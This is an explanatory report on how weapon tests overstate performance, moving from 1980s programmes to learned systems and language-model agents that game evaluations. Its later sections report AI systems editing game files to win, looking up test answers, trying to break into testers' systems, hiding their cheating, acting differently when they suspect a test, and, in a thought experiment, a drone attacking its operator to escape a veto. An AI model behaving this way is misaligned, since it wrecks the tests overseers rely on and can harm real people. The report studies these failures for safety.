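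The most realistic test ran from April to June 1985 and produced 51 valid half-hour trials of simulated combat. The Army had decided in advance that the gun would count as effective if it cut friendly losses to air attack by 27% to 36% compared with the Vulcan, the gun it was meant to replace. Four groups of evaluators then reached different conclusions.

| Evaluator | Main basis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
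| Army experimentation centre | More than 1,200 chances to engage aircraft | Ineffective in its mission |
| Army operational test agency | The trials, minus some that it excluded | Met the loss criterion, but broke down too often and took too long to repair |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
| Operational test office | The same data as the Army | Did not adequately protect the force, and unsuitable for combat |

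The experimentation centre doubted that 51 trials were enough, so it gave more weight to the 1,200 individual chances to engage. These were not independent results, because those within the same half-hour shared a crew, terrain and weather. The Army's test agency excluded trials in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat. This is defensible in principle, since no gun can prevent losses that would not have happened anyway. However, it made a small sample smaller, and the agency chose which trials to exclude after they had taken place. The Pentagon told GAO that the Army's final assessment was more favourable than the centre's because more and better data had become available.

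The Army and the operational test office also judged the gun by different standards. If a force defended by Vulcans lost 20 vehicles, the Sergeant York could pass by keeping losses to about 13 to 15, even if those losses were still too high. The gun could therefore protect the force better than the Vulcan and still protect it badly, which is roughly what the office concluded. Helicopters that stayed beyond the gun's range did heavy damage. The Army agreed that the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters, which the drones in New Mexico could not imitate. The gun was also ready for use at most 64% of the time, though the requirement was 90%.

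Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger accepted the office's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after Ford Aerospace had delivered 64 guns.

### The Bradley fighting vehicle

In the mid-1980s the Army fired anti-tank weapons at the Bradley, a vehicle that carries an infantry squad into battle, to find out how vulnerable it was. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that the first phase of these tests did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or the casualties to expect in combat. The Army had collected too little information and set up conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable. The Army's report also left out expected casualties and hits that would destroy the whole vehicle.

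The best-known critic was James Burton, an Air Force colonel who monitored the tests for the Pentagon. He and General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, testified at a House hearing in January 1986, according to the witness list in *regarding bradley fighting vehicle* (2023). Burton's memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, and a 1998 television comedy based on it made the dispute famous, but both present Burton's side.

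GAO compared the monitor's evaluation with the Pentagon's report to Congress. The monitor had found that most anti-armour weapons did considerable damage and that ammunition stored on board would be a major hazard to the crew. He also reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. He mainly measured casualties per shot rather than damage to the vehicle. The two can differ greatly because an anti-tank warhead's narrow, very fast jet of metal can kill several people in the troop compartment but leave a hole that is easy to repair.

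The choice of aiming points can affect the result just as much. Suppose ammunition lies behind a fifth of the vehicle's side, and any shot that reaches it destroys the vehicle. Ten shots at random points would all miss the ammunition only about 11% of the time. Ten shots at carefully chosen points could miss it every time, and the Army could truthfully report no catastrophic losses.

Testers can have good reason to aim away from a vehicle's ammunition. A vehicle that burns out on the first shot cannot be tested again, and engineers may want to know what happens when a shot hits another part of the hull. GAO accepted that the tests gave some insight into the Bradley's vulnerability, but said a proper assessment also needed data from the Army's vulnerability models. Shots placed for engineering reasons are not enough on their own to predict losses in combat, where the enemy has no reason to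 avoid hitting the ammunition.

The second phase began in March 1986, but the Army suspended it because of a disagreement with the Department of Defense, according to GAO's November 1986 report, also titled *Bradley Vehicle*. The test results still led to a better design, in which the Army decided to move the ammunition to different places inside the vehicle, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that, in later tests, the Army planned to fire too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to give statistically significant results, and that its planned combat trials included neither helicopters nor a mainly armoured enemy.

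### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Until the 1980s, American missile-defence interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to destroy a target any other way. The Army set up the Homing Overlay Experiment to test whether an interceptor could use an infrared sensor to steer into an incoming warhead and destroy it by collision. *Ballistic Missile Defense*, the full GAO report by Spencer, Walter and colleagues on the experiment, describes the intended target as representative of Soviet re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back into the atmosphere. A test counted as a success if the interceptor hit the target.

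The first three flights missed, two because of hardware faults and one apparently because of software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense* (2007). The fourth hit its target on 10 June 1984. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's new missile-defence programme, treated that one hit as evidence that non-nuclear interceptors were promising.

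In 1993 the New York Times reported that officials had rigged the fourth test, misleading Congress as well as the Soviet Union. The report relied on four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. The Independent quoted an anonymous source as saying that the target carried a beacon and the interceptor had a matching receiver. Weinberger called the claim that Congress had been deceived "a pile of nonsense". William Inglis, the civilian test director, acknowledged the beacons but told The Independent that their only purpose was to let ground crews track the missiles safely.

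GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviet Union by making near misses look like hits. The Pentagon never told Congress about the plan. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that the target carried explosives that would go off even if the interceptor missed. The plan was in place for the first two flights but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third.

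GAO found that the hit in the fourth test was real. The interceptor's own infrared sensor guided it to the target, and the collision destroyed the target. The target carried a radar beacon, but the interceptor had no receiver for it, according to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by the Army missile-defence command's historical office that quotes GAO's investigators. The Army has an obvious interest, but its account is consistent with GAO's findings.

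However, GAO also found that the Pentagon had made the target easier to see in infrared and had not told Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and it concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the experiment's performance. That conclusion seems generous, because if the purpose was to hit something representative of a Soviet warhead, members of Congress needed to know how the target differed from one.

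The investigation came too late to change the programme. Les Aspin, then Secretary of Defense, had declared the end of the Strategic Defense Initiative in May 1993, after it had spent more than $30 billion.

### What Congress changed

Congress established the operational test office in a law of 24 September 1983. The Homing Overlay hit came nine months later, and the decisive Sergeant York tests and the Bradley dispute came later still. These dates do not quite fit the explanation, sometimes given, that Congress created the office because of scandals like these.

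The Sergeant York may still have contributed, because GAO had published warnings about the programme in 1980 and January 1983. In June 1983, GAO (1983) also identified the general problem, reporting that realistic testing needed targets that duplicated enemy weapons as closely as possible and that the Pentagon should plan better for such targets.

The 1983 law bars a full production decision until the office's director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. GAO reviewed major weapons after the law passed and found that the data sheets Congress received omitted or misrepresented some operational test results, a weakness that the direct report to Congress addressed. The B-1B bomber, the Air Launched Cruise Missile and the Sergeant York were among the weapons that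 had begun production with too little operational testing.

The law applied only to full production, not to the smaller batches that come first. The Army had ordered 146 Sergeant Yorks, at a cost of about $1.5 billion, before anyone tested the gun in realistic combat conditions. The Pentagon pointed out that it had decided to produce the gun before the law passed, but GAO warned that the same thing could happen in other accelerated programmes. The office still exists, although the Pentagon cut its staff sharply in 2025.

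The Bradley dispute had a more direct effect. GAO testified in December 1987 that concerns about the vehicle's survival had led Congress to order further tests in the defence authorization act for 1987. The same act made live-fire testing a general requirement. Before full production, a vehicle or other weapon designed to protect its users must be fired at in realistic tests with the munitions it is likely to face in combat, while carrying its normal load of fuel and explosives.

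### Three ways to make a test easier to pass

The most obvious way to make a test easier to pass is to use a target that is easier to detect. In space, the infrared light that reaches a sensor falls with the square of the distance, so doubling a target's brightness lets the sensor detect it 41% farther away. Suppose an interceptor closing on its target at four miles a second first detects it at 200 miles, which leaves 50 seconds to correct course. If the target were twice as bright, the interceptor would have about 71 seconds. The advantage is smaller for radar because the signal has to travel out and back. Doubling the strength of a target's echo adds about 19% to the detection range. Testers of a loitering munition could similarly make a tank easier to detect by running its engine until it was unusually hot.

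A weapon can also pass because its tests leave out a condition that matters. This is harder to spot from a test report, because the report has no data on tests that were never run. The Army's original plan for the Sergeant York postponed tests of cold-weather performance, durability under battlefield stress and electromagnetic interference until after production had begun. The missing condition can also be how an enemy would behave, as when the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game, restricted the opposing commander.

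The remaining way to pass a test without showing that the weapon works is to change what counts as success. A missile-defence flight test usually has several objectives, such as showing that a sensor works or collecting data for a computer model. It can achieve most of them even if the interceptor misses its target. The Congressional Research Service compiled results for several programmes that show how much success in meeting objectives can differ from success in hitting targets.

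| Programme | Hits out of intercept attempts | Objectives that officials counted as met |
|---|---|---|
| ERIS (the Army's successor to Homing Overlay), 1991–92 | 1 of 4 | About half |
| LEAP (Navy), 1992–95 | 1 of 5 | 82% of primary objectives and all secondary ones |
| THAAD (Army), 1995–99 | 2 of 9 | About half |
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense, 2002–05 | 2 of 5 | About 80% of primary objectives |

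Counting objectives makes sense for engineers, because they can learn a lot from a miss. The Army's historical office says the three failed Homing Overlay flights supplied 90% of the data the programme needed. But someone who reads that a programme met 82% of its objectives may think its weapon usually hits the target.

Officials can also raise a success rate by leaving some failures out of the count. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the American programme, argued for counting success in the "endgame", the final approach to the target, and setting aside flights that failed earlier. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated in *An Assessment of the MDA's 'Endgame Success' Argument* that including the earlier failures reduced the success rate of systems designed to hit warheads in mid-flight to 41%. The group has long criticised missile defence, but its objection is sound, because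 a booster that fails to launch leaves a city just as undefended as an interceptor that misses. The endgame rate is still useful to engineers checking whether the homing sensor works.

### When a simplified target is fair

Programme officials can reasonably defend easy tests. An early test is meant to show whether an idea can work at all, and engineers often learn more by adding difficulties one at a time than from a realistic trial in which several things fail together. If the first Homing Overlay interceptors had missed a faint target, engineers would not have known whether the sensor or the steering had failed.

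Easy tests are also good at exposing bad designs, but passing one is only weak evidence that a design is sound. Suppose a sound interceptor would hit an enhanced target 90% of the time and an unsound one would hit it 60% of the time. A miss would divide the odds that the design is sound by four, but a hit would multiply them by only 1.5. Against a realistic target, the hit rates might be 70% and 10%, and a hit would then multiply the odds by seven. Officials who treat a hit on an enhanced target as though it were a hit on a realistic one will therefore be far too confident in the design.

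The defence works best when a harder test will come before any decision to buy or field the weapon. Homing Overlay largely met that condition, since it was an experiment and the Army was not about to deploy the interceptor. The Sergeant York did not, because its first realistic operational test came in the fourth year of production. Decision-makers also need to know how testers simplified the target so they can tell which harder tests remain. The Pentagon handled that disclosure poorly for Homing Overlay, though GAO considered the enhancement itself reasonable.

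The argument weakens as a programme gets older. The United States installed the first Ground-based Midcourse Defense interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004 and declared the system operational. In January 2007 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the deployed system had still not been tested successfully against the kinds of targets it was meant to stop.

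## How can a learned system score well without doing the task?

Test results overstated the performance of the Sergeant York, the Bradley and the Homing Overlay interceptor because people had chosen convenient targets, aiming points or measures. A learned system can score too well even when nobody has made its test easy. It learns from examples or trial and error instead of following rules that engineers wrote, so it may have learned something that works only in the test. It may respond to an accidental feature of the test pictures, or its training data may have included the test material. It may also exploit a fault in the simulator, or behave differently when something reveals that it is being tested.

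### Recognising the background instead of the tank

Teachers of machine learning have long told a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held out for testing and then failed in use. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story and found that their details conflict and none can be traced to a first-hand account. The story is probably a legend, though it may have grown out of real work in the 1960s on finding tanks in aerial photographs.

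The mechanism in the story is real, and researchers call it shortcut learning. Suppose a contractor films tanks on a muddy training ground and takes most of its other pictures elsewhere, so that mud appears in 95% of the pictures with tanks and 5% of those without. Training adjusts the recogniser to reduce its errors on these pictures. A large patch of brown is easier to detect than the outline of a half-hidden vehicle, so the recogniser soon learns the rule "mud means tank", which is right 95% of the time. With few errors left to correct, training then does little to teach it the vehicle's shape. The rule scores 95% again when the contractor tests the recogniser on pictures kept back from the same filming. On a battlefield where mud is equally common with and without tanks, it would be right half the time.

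The best-measured case comes from medicine. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other did. The network could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Its performance measure was the chance that an X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. The network achieved 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.82 at a third. A rule that scored X-rays only by hospital system would have achieved 0.86 on the first two.

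Military data can have the same defect. MSTAR, a collection of radar images of armoured vehicles that the American military gathered in the 1990s, is still a standard test for target recognisers. Weijie Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks trained on it partly rely on the ground around the vehicle, because each type of vehicle tends to appear against its own background in both the training and the test images.

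The shortcut can also be a mark left by the equipment or the photographer. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a classifier that scored well on horses relied on a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. A weapon's classifier could likewise rely on a time stamp, or on a scratch on the lens of the one camera that filmed the tanks.

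Varied training data reduces the risk but may not remove it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but field-test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Repeated adjustment fits the weapon to Europe and makes it worse in the other landscapes it was trained on. The developers would see only the European scores, which would keep improving.

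### Test material that the system has already seen

A system trained on its test material can score well from memory, as the recognisers in the earlier example did. Test material can easily leak into training data by accident.

Suppose a drone films one tank for a minute at 30 frames a second, giving 1,800 pictures. An engineer shuffles them, trains a recogniser on 80% and tests it on the other 20%. For about 96% of the test pictures, the recogniser has trained on a picture taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later, because there is only about a 4% chance that both neighbouring pictures also landed in the test set. The engineer can truthfully report that no picture appears in both sets, but the test mostly measures whether the recogniser has memorised that tank on that afternoon.

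Even carefully studied collections contain such copies. In 2020, Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two of the most widely used sets of small test images, had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. Thousands of researchers had used both sets for a decade. Far fewer people would be able to spot duplicates in a military programme's secret data.

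Software agents can also find the answers during the test. In these programs, a language model, the technology behind chatbots, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate. According to NIST, the testing company Scale AI found models searching the web for test answers, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked the site that hosted many of the tests.

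An image recogniser in a munition cannot look anything up, so test data can leak to it only during training and tuning. An agent that searches intelligence databases for a commander could also find the answers during the test. If its testers replay an old operation, the after-action report may be in one of those databases.

### Faults in the simulator

Developers usually train controllers, the programs that steer a vehicle or manoeuvre an aircraft, in simulators, because trial and error with real aircraft would be slow and expensive. But every simulator is an approximation and can contain programming errors. The learning algorithm tries an enormous number of actions, and a high score counts the same whether it comes from skill or from one of these errors. Exploiting such errors is one form of specification gaming, in which a learning system satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended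 one.

In an early case from the 1990s, Robert Feldt used a process modelled on evolution to design software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The software was supposed to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on it. Some of the evolved programs earned perfect scores by applying a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero. That force would have torn a real aircraft apart, but more runs in the same simulator would not have exposed the fault, because they would have produced the same perfect score.

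The simulator can also work as designed and reward the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets whenever they reappeared. Its boat rammed other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

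General-purpose models can also alter the test itself. TIME described a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a non-profit, asked language models to beat a chess program far stronger than any human. In one game, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly, and then edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. Such opportunities are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 10 tests for agents and found 219 flaws that would let an agent score without doing the work.

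### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, the best-known military contest for learned controllers. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range, using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset 5–0.

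The program won largely by shooting head-on. When two fighters turn to face each other, each is briefly in front of the other's gun, and the program aimed accurately enough to score hits in that moment. American training rules forbid human pilots from practising this attack on each other because two aircraft closing head-on at several hundred miles an hour each can easily collide.

The simulator also gave the program the other aircraft's exact position and motion, even when a pilot would have lost sight of that aircraft. A real fighter would have to estimate these from radar and cameras, with delays, errors and gaps. The human pilot had to look for the opponent through a headset and could not feel the aircraft accelerate.

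Heron's program won with head-on shots, which were legal in the contest and which a force might want an uncrewed fighter to take in a war. The result is good evidence that a learned controller can outfly an expert when it has the exact position of everything. It is much weaker evidence about a real aircraft, because the winning tactic depended on precise aiming, which required information that only the simulator could provide.

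DARPA kept testing after the 5–0 score rather than treating it as certification. It moved to a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, which learned programs began flying in December 2022 and flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Over 21 test flights, the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which gives some idea of how much work remained.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

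On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in an American Air Force simulation. The story came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) recounts that the simulation never took place. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton explained that it was a thought experiment.

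In Hamilton's story, the drone earned points for destroying air-defence sites, but a human operator could forbid an attack. Suppose there are 12 sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids attacks on four. A drone that obeys earns 80 points, while one that first kills the operator earns 120. If the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that total falls to 70 and obedience scores higher. But the drone can still earn 120 by destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders, which is what it did in the story. The deduction applies to only one way of escaping the veto and leaves the reward for escaping it in place.

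Hamilton said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. That seems right for a system that learns by trial and error from such a badly designed score. However, the algorithm could discover the strategy only if the simulator let a missile destroy the operator and the tower. If it left them out, the drone would pass every test even though its score had the same fault, and nobody would learn what a later version would do if it could attack them.

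Wood argues that tests are meant to find such behaviour, and that a drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review and go back for more work. Wood worries more that public outrage over a bad test result teaches developers to hide bad results. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation and fuel systems and some of their communications as they crossed the International Date Line. A manufacturer that knew of such a fault and feared the headlines could keep its test flights away from the line. The warning is fair, but it applies mainly to developmental testing, because a fault that appears in the final trials before fielding is a good reason to stop.

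### Volkswagen's test detector

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the clearest precedent for a product that detected when it was being tested. Regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds, so the wheels turned but the steering wheel hardly moved. Software in the cars monitored the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the emission controls fully when the readings matched a test. On the road it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the notice the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

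More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because they accurately measured what the cars emitted in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the truth only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. A munition's software could detect a government test range even more easily, since it usually has access to the munition's coordinates.

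Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detector on purpose, but the same behaviour can arise without intent. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to prevent small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that had sped up. Programs soon evolved that responded to the test environment's distinctive inputs by not copying themselves, and they survived. When Ofria made the inputs indistinguishable, other programs evolved that sped up only at random, so some of them passed by luck. These programs were far simpler than a modern controller, yet they evolved to detect the test given just a penalty that applied only there and a signal that identified it.

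### How often do language-model agents cheat?

Most of the recent measurements of cheating come from general-purpose language models, not weapons, but the Pentagon is buying such models for command systems. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

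The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined cheating in its own hacking exercises. Each exercise required a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within limits set by the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Another language model reviewed the complete logs, and staff checked its accuracy against examples of cheating they had found by hand. Every model tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 of 475 runs. These are minimum figures, because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts.

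Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions and probing the test software for the answer. One exercise was impossible because staff had set it up wrongly, and the model kept trying until it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems. When asked afterwards, models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

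In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents exploit loopholes instead of completing a task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

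The lowest of these rates shows that ability does not inevitably lead to cheating, but it could still be too high for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of opportunities and each is independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is about 98%.

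Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that its rate was 11% on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate of any model, while Grok's was 78%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post (peralice, 2026), reported that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time in a third set of tasks, many of them built as traps. Opus 5.5 cheated less than most models in all three tests, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. None of the tests measured how often an agent would cheat in a military headquarters.

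### When a model suspects a test

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested. The ability to tell, called evaluation awareness, may change a model's behaviour. In the LessWrong experiment, peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line to the instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The result covers one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 looked honest at first only because it had misdescribed what its own code did.

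In most tests of the newest models, testers now see signs that the model is aware of being tested. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this question may still answer it wrongly, so Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examine a model's tendency to raise the question separately from its ability to distinguish a test from real use.

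The danger arises when a model suspects a test more often in tests than in real use, since a model that suspected one everywhere might behave the same way in both. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a long task, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases but only 5% to 23% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

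All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, apparently because of what they thought it was about. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the genuine warning for a trap and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered its score. This may also explain the effect on Fable 5.2, since the added line named behaviour as the thing being measured.

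The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and its sample of six models from one company is small. Still, it shows that awareness of being tested can push a score in either direction, so a tester cannot correct for it by subtracting a few points. An agent in a command system might ignore a genuine ceasefire message in an exercise because it assumes testers faked it, then obey the same message in a war. It might also obey the message in the exercise and ignore it in the war.

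Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable way to check whether it notices tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw GPT-5.6 Sol mention being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed as many and written about fewer. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

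The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a simulation, could be worse in a weapon. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

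### Which systems are exposed?

These problems do not threaten every weapon equally.

| Problem | Image recogniser | Controller trained by trial and error | Language-model agent in a command system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | The main danger | Possible, for example through habits of the simulated enemy | Possible |
| Leaked test material | During training and tuning | If training scenarios reappear in the test | During training, and by looking up answers in the test |
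| Simulator or scoring faults | Mainly if it learns from artificial images | The main danger | Yes, including altering the test software |
| Different behaviour in a test | If someone builds it in, or through a shortcut | Also if training penalises something only in recognisable tests | Yes, including guessing what the test measures |

A recogniser that labels one picture at a time can work better on the test range than elsewhere because it has learned the range's scenery. It does this without reasoning about why it is shown a picture, and testing it on pictures from other places can reveal the shortcut. A controller trained by trial and error has more ways to go wrong because its actions affect what happens next, so it can steer towards any state in which the score is wrong. It does not need a concept of a test to do this either. Only a language-model agent is likely to infer from an implausible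 file name that it is in an exercise, guess what the examiners want and look for the answers.

Many weapons will combine these components. In a future strike, a language-model agent might propose the search area, a learned controller fly the munition there and a recogniser pick the target. Testing each component separately would not measure how it affects the next, even if all three scored well. For instance, if the agent sends the munition to a district unlike any in the recogniser's test pictures, the recogniser's score no longer applies.

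The agent may also change after its test. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory is not the same system from week to week, even if nobody updates its software, and that it may choose information sources and tools that were not part of the tested configuration. An agent that passed in March could by September have stored six months of commanders' approvals and refusals. It might have learned from them which kinds of proposal are approved quickly, and approval speed is another score it could raise without choosing better targets.

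## What do the rules require before fielding?

American rules specify in detail who must test and approve an autonomous weapon, but few of their provisions would make a test harder to game. Directive 3000.09 and a 2024 manual on testing AI bind the whole Department of Defense. But the department's 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing are only advisory, unless a programme office's contract or test plan adopts them.

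### What the directive asks of a test

The Department of Defense directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" developmental and operational testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The requirement applies however the department buys the weapon, and whether or not the operational test office oversees the programme. The directive does not set a number of trials or a passing score. This is understandable because it covers weapons as different as ship-defence guns and loitering munitions, but officials must therefore decide what counts as rigorous for each weapon.

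The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. The weapon must complete each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, repeatedly test the software's resistance to hacking, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

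The clause on adaptive adversaries probably does the most to discourage gaming. A contractor can tune a recogniser to ignore ten known decoys, but it is harder to prepare for a new one that the opposing team builds after watching those ten fail. The directive does not specify who plays the adversary or how freely they may improvise, so a fixed list of decoys might be enough on a lenient reading.

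In the two senior reviews, officials mostly check that the right work has been done. Before formal development, they verify seven points about the design and the plans. For example, the design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the planned testing must be strict enough for the harm an unintended attack could do. Before fielding, they verify seven more points, including trained operators, a final legal review, and a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

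Before a weapon is fielded, testing must have assessed its performance, reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, but the directive does not specify how good the results must be. This prevents contractors from aiming at a set passing mark, but it also lets officials choose the standard after seeing the results. That choice can decide whether the weapon passes, as it did for the Sergeant York.

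### Retesting after a change

The directive requires further testing when a weapon changes after its first operational test, to make sure the change has not degraded critical safety features. The operational test office decides how much testing is needed. Testers must also identify any new "operating state", a status such as searching, tracking or attacking. Each new or revised state needs tests of its own. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

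This scheme suits software that engineers write by hand. If the engineers let the munition go straight from searching to attacking, the change appears in the list of permitted transitions and testers know where to look. Retraining the recogniser on new pictures may change how the munition labels thousands of objects without changing any state or transition. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the list of states would not show testers which pictures the new version gets wrong.

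A substantial change to the algorithms also requires a new senior review if it takes the weapon outside its earlier approval. The directive does not specify whether retraining the same network on different data counts as a substantial change. An office that retrains every month could describe each version as a small update, although the twelfth version might have little in common with the one officials approved.

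Monitoring after fielding is meant to catch some of these problems, but it may be patchy. KJZZ reported that three of the ten project officials in GAO's 2026 survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey included surveillance and decision-support tools as well as weapons, so the directive would not have required monitoring for all ten.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

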